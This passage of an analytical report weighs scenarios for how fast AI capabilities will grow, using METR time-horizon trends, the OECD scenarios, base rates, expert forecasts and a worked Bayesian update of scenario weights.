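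| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | DNA sequencing |

These are evidently 24-hour days. Eight doublings from the starting value of 137 minutes give 585 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work.

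Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible because they found arguments for and against each. Progress could stall if larger models bring smaller gains and reasoning skills do not carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields. But even disappointing methods usually bring some improvement, and new methods have appeared regularly. The case for acceleration depended partly on whether AI speeds up programmers, and the evidence in 2025 was mixed. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company found that programmers completed tasks 26% faster with AI, while METR's trial found that experienced programmers were about 20% slower with it.

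The OECD scenarios come without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, also offers scenarios for testing policies and does not treat them as predictions. Such scenarios are useful for finding plans that would fail in one of them. But two plausible scenarios can differ greatly in probability, and a government with a limited budget needs some idea of which is more likely.

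Later measurements exceed some of the OECD's figures. On the path for continued progress, the horizon would have been about 5 hours in June 2026, or nearly 8 if the starting value is raised by 55% to allow for METR's newer tasks. The acceleration path is almost the same at that date. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that month was 11.3 hours, though METR did not consider it robust. The 4-hour ceiling in the stall scenario is too low, because even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was above 5 hours. A stall could still happen, but it would start from a higher level than that scenario assumes.

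The acceleration scenario is very sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues describe as fairly arbitrary. If the reduction were 30%, AI would reach the scenario's capabilities in 2027. If it were 3%, AI would reach them in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

### Three ways to estimate the chances

The simplest method is to extend the trend. Epoch AI's test on unseen data gives some support for doing this over six months, the main period over which it scored the curves. Over longer periods, the forecast depends heavily on which past data are used. Between December 2026 and December 2030, the time horizon would grow 175-fold if it doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run pace, and 87,000-fold if it doubled every 89 days, the pace since 2024. Extending the trend also gives no estimate of the chance that it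 will end.

Base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, can help weigh these outcomes. The speed of passenger aircraft rose greatly between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Processor clock speeds climbed for decades, then levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced more heat than their makers could remove.

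Yet Moore's law, the OECD's example of steady progress, describes the same industry. After clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and gave it several processors, so computing power kept growing. Whether the trend in chips ended therefore depends on whether one measures clock speed or computing power. Something similar happened in AI when OpenAI's gains from pretraining shrank but reasoning models kept capabilities rising.

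There is also no representative list of technologies to count. Hobbs and colleagues picked one example to illustrate each scenario, so the fact that two of the four trends slowed or stopped does not imply a 50% chance for AI. A simple rule avoids the choice of examples. If a trend has lasted T years, and today is a random moment in its lifetime, then

chance that it lasts at least t more years = T / (T + t)

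METR's trend is about seven years old. A rule based only on a trend's age gives it an 88% chance of lasting one more year and a 64% chance of lasting four. If the current trend began with reasoning models in 2024, the chances are 67% and 33%. The rule uses no other information about AI, and it doesn't distinguish between a trend ending in a slowdown and one ending in an acceleration.

The third method is to model the inputs separately, as Whitfill and colleagues did with compute. It uses more of the evidence and can give a date for a slowdown, but the result depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose progress relies on four inputs, and each has an 80% chance of growing fast enough until 2030.

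| How the inputs combine | Chance of steady progress |
|---|---|
| All four are necessary, and their chances are independent | 41% |
| All four succeed or fail together, for example because all depend on investors | 80% |
| Any one is enough, and their chances are independent | Over 99% |

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) made an early forecast that growth in the time horizon would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar estimate that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold a year and would, in 2026, approach the total available for training, which was growing only fourfold. The argument is sound but incomplete. However, METR saw no slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, so either the compute limit has not yet taken effect or something else has made up for it.

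The recent trend is the best guide to the next year. For 2028 to 2030, forecasters need to model inputs, because limits on compute should begin to matter by then. Base rates are a reason to keep some probability on a stall even when nobody can name its cause.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026, after METR published its findings on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's update, which thezvi quotes, uses two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research, and a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work.

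Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI centre, gave his forecast in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel's forecast comes from an essay that The Long Game quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, gave two estimates in a debate on 27 November.

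| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
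| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows down much, so an overall probability has to include the chance that someone does. For example, if the chance of an automated white-collar workforce before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 37.5%.

Erdil's two estimates, a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040, are compatible. The first is about 11% a year. If we treat his milestones as the same, the second leaves another 30 percentage points for the following 11 years, or about 4% a year. An intelligence explosion would then be more likely in the next two years than in any later two, which makes sense if compute grows fastest now and more slowly after about 2030.

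In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute. This matters because a computer can check a proof with little compute, while researchers may need a large training run to test a new method.

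Christiano also sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years and thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. The first claim is too strong, because the limits on compute around 2030 are some evidence of a slowdown, even though better methods might make up for them.

The agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears because they share a source. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest influence, and Patel's essay and Christiano's talks came soon after the report. If METR overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, all these forecasts are probably too early. thezvi, who was less surprised by METR's findings, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

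The nine experts whom the OECD consulted in 2025 had a wider range of views. Most of the capabilities they expected for 2030 fell between the slowdown and steady-progress scenarios. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades. Nine people are too few for reliable averages, and they answered a year before METR's investigation, but they did not all base their views on one report.

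### How earlier forecasts turned out

The *Timelines Forecast* (2025) for the scenario *AI 2027* gives medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, with ranges that begin in 2026 or 2027 and in two cases extend beyond 2050. All three medians are later than 2027, though that was among the most likely single years. The scenario is often described as a prediction that AI would take over programming in 2027, but the forecast was less certain than that.

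The group has since changed its dates several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for writing software that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the dates slightly earlier. In November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

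The original scenario, *AI 2027*, has predicted the speed of research better than its revision. The AI Futures Project calculates that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance. Naam's comparison with real research tasks showed that the scenario was far too optimistic about unsupervised work.

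Sceptics have a mixed record too. Marcus thought in late 2024 that progress was stuck, and Ge and colleagues' single S-curve levelled off early. Both soon proved wrong. Greenblatt, as thezvi recalls, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 just a 6% chance. People are still essential to AI research in late 2026, so Greenblatt was probably right to doubt that forecast.

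Forecasters have tended to underestimate gains on tasks that are easy to check, and some have predicted too early a date for AI to work unsupervised. This pattern comes from only about two years of unusually fast progress, so it might not last. For now, it is a reason to expect high benchmark scores sooner than cautious forecasters do, and to be more sceptical of early dates for full automation.

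Within about a year, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates several years later and then most of the way back. If one investigation can move a forecast by three years, the forecast's range should be at least three years wide.

### A joint example

The same forecast has to cover both what the leaders will reach and when others will catch up. Under the five-point rule, a capability 30 index points above today's frontier corresponds to six doublings of the time horizon. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the horizon at 50% success would rise from 2.2 hours to about 140, almost a month of full-time work. It might rise less, because horizons on real work have so far grown more slowly than the rule implies.

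The table uses the catch-up model with its earlier illustrative numbers, except that in the stall nobody, followers included, gets past today's frontier.

| Scenario | Frontier's speed (points a year) | Leaders reach the new level | Followers reach the new level | Followers reach today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30 | 1 year | 7 months later | 5 months from now |
| Steady trend | 15 | 2 years | 6 months later | 6 months from now |
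| Slowdown | 5 | 6 years | At almost the same time | 8 months from now |
| Stall | 0 | Never | Never | 10 months from now |

The next table gives three sample sets of weights for the scenarios and shows what follows from each. The middle set puts 5% on a stall because METR found nothing likely to stop progress within 12 months, and even halving spending on AI chips would probably not stop it. It puts 30% on an acceleration because there is good evidence for one at Anthropic, but most of that evidence is unpublished and concerns tasks that are easy to check.

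| | Sceptical | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a stall | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Weight on a slowdown | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Weight on a steady trend | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Weight on an acceleration | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Leaders reach the new level within 18 months | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Leaders reach it within 3 years | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Followers reach it within 2 years | 10% | 30% | 65% |
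| Followers reach today's frontier within a year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sceptic and the optimist disagree strongly about the new capability, but they agree that today's best capabilities will spread within a year. A hospital or power company can prepare for attackers with models as good as today's best without first deciding whether AI progress will stall.

The 100% in the last row holds only within the model. If the US restrictions of autumn 2026 halved both the followers' own pace and the strength of fast following, followers would need 8 to 20 months to reach today's frontier, depending on the scenario. They would take longest in a stall, because the leaders would produce nothing new to learn from.

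Averaging the scenarios obscures how widely the possible dates vary. With the middle weights, the frontier's average speed is 16.75 points a year, so the leaders would reach the new level in about 21 months. But under the same weights, there is a 25% chance that they need six years or never get there, and a 30% chance that they need only one year, which would leave much less time to prepare.

One scenario can also follow another. Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year until the end of 2028, and limits on compute then slow it to 5 points a year. It would reach 30 points above today's level just before the slowdown, but wouldn't reach 60 points above today's level until the end of 2034. Someone worried about the nearer capability should therefore give less weight to limits expected around 2030 than someone planning for the more distant one.

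### Observations that should change the weights

New evidence should change the weights according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the evidence under that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

This example starts from the middle set of weights and uses invented probabilities. Suppose no public model clearly improves on today's best for six months. The chance of that might be 80% in a stall, 60% in a slowdown and 10% in a steady trend. It might also be 10% in an acceleration, because developers could be withholding their strongest models. Suppose inspectors then look inside the leading companies and find nothing better there either. The chance of that would be 100% in a stall or a slowdown, 50% in a steady trend and 20% in an acceleration.

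| | At the start | After six quiet months | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 5% | 17% | 21% |
| Slowdown | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Steady trend | 45% | 19% | 12% |
| Acceleration | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Leaders reach the new level within 3 years | 75% | 32% | 15% |

The inspection halves the remaining chance of reaching the new level within three years. Regular outside access to unreleased models, like the access METR had at Anthropic, would therefore help a lot in answering the question.

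Several other observations should move the weights in 2027:

- OpenAI's horizon at 80% success on internal tasks was about 16 minutes in October 2026. If it doubles every 89 days, it will be 4.6 hours a year later. With a doubling every five months it will be about 84 minutes, and with one every 19 months only 25. These outcomes are far enough apart to tell a fast trend on real work from a slow one, provided OpenAI keeps the mix of tasks the same.
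- A second investigation at Anthropic could show whether growth in AECI is still speeding up, which would raise the weight on an acceleration, or falling back towards its old rate, which would lower it.
- If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed, unless the leading companies slow down substantially before then. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to count as an excuse.
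- Useful results on work that is hard to grade, such as the design of new AI evaluations, would show that fast progress extends beyond mathematics and programming.
- A fall in data-centre construction that lasts several quarters should raise the weight on a slowdown from about 2029, but hardly change the forecast for 2027.
- The lag of Chinese models that begin training after February 2027 should change the estimates for followers. It is only weak evidence about the frontier.

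Revenue is harder to interpret. In the interview with Christiano, Patel asked why the AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Slower growth could mean that the new capabilities are less useful than benchmarks suggest, which would favour the sceptical weights. It could also mean that customers adopt AI slowly or have switched to cheaper open models, and neither would be evidence that the frontier is slowing. Whatever the cause, weak revenue makes it harder for developers to pay for more compute, so a year or more of it would raise the chance of a slowdown later.
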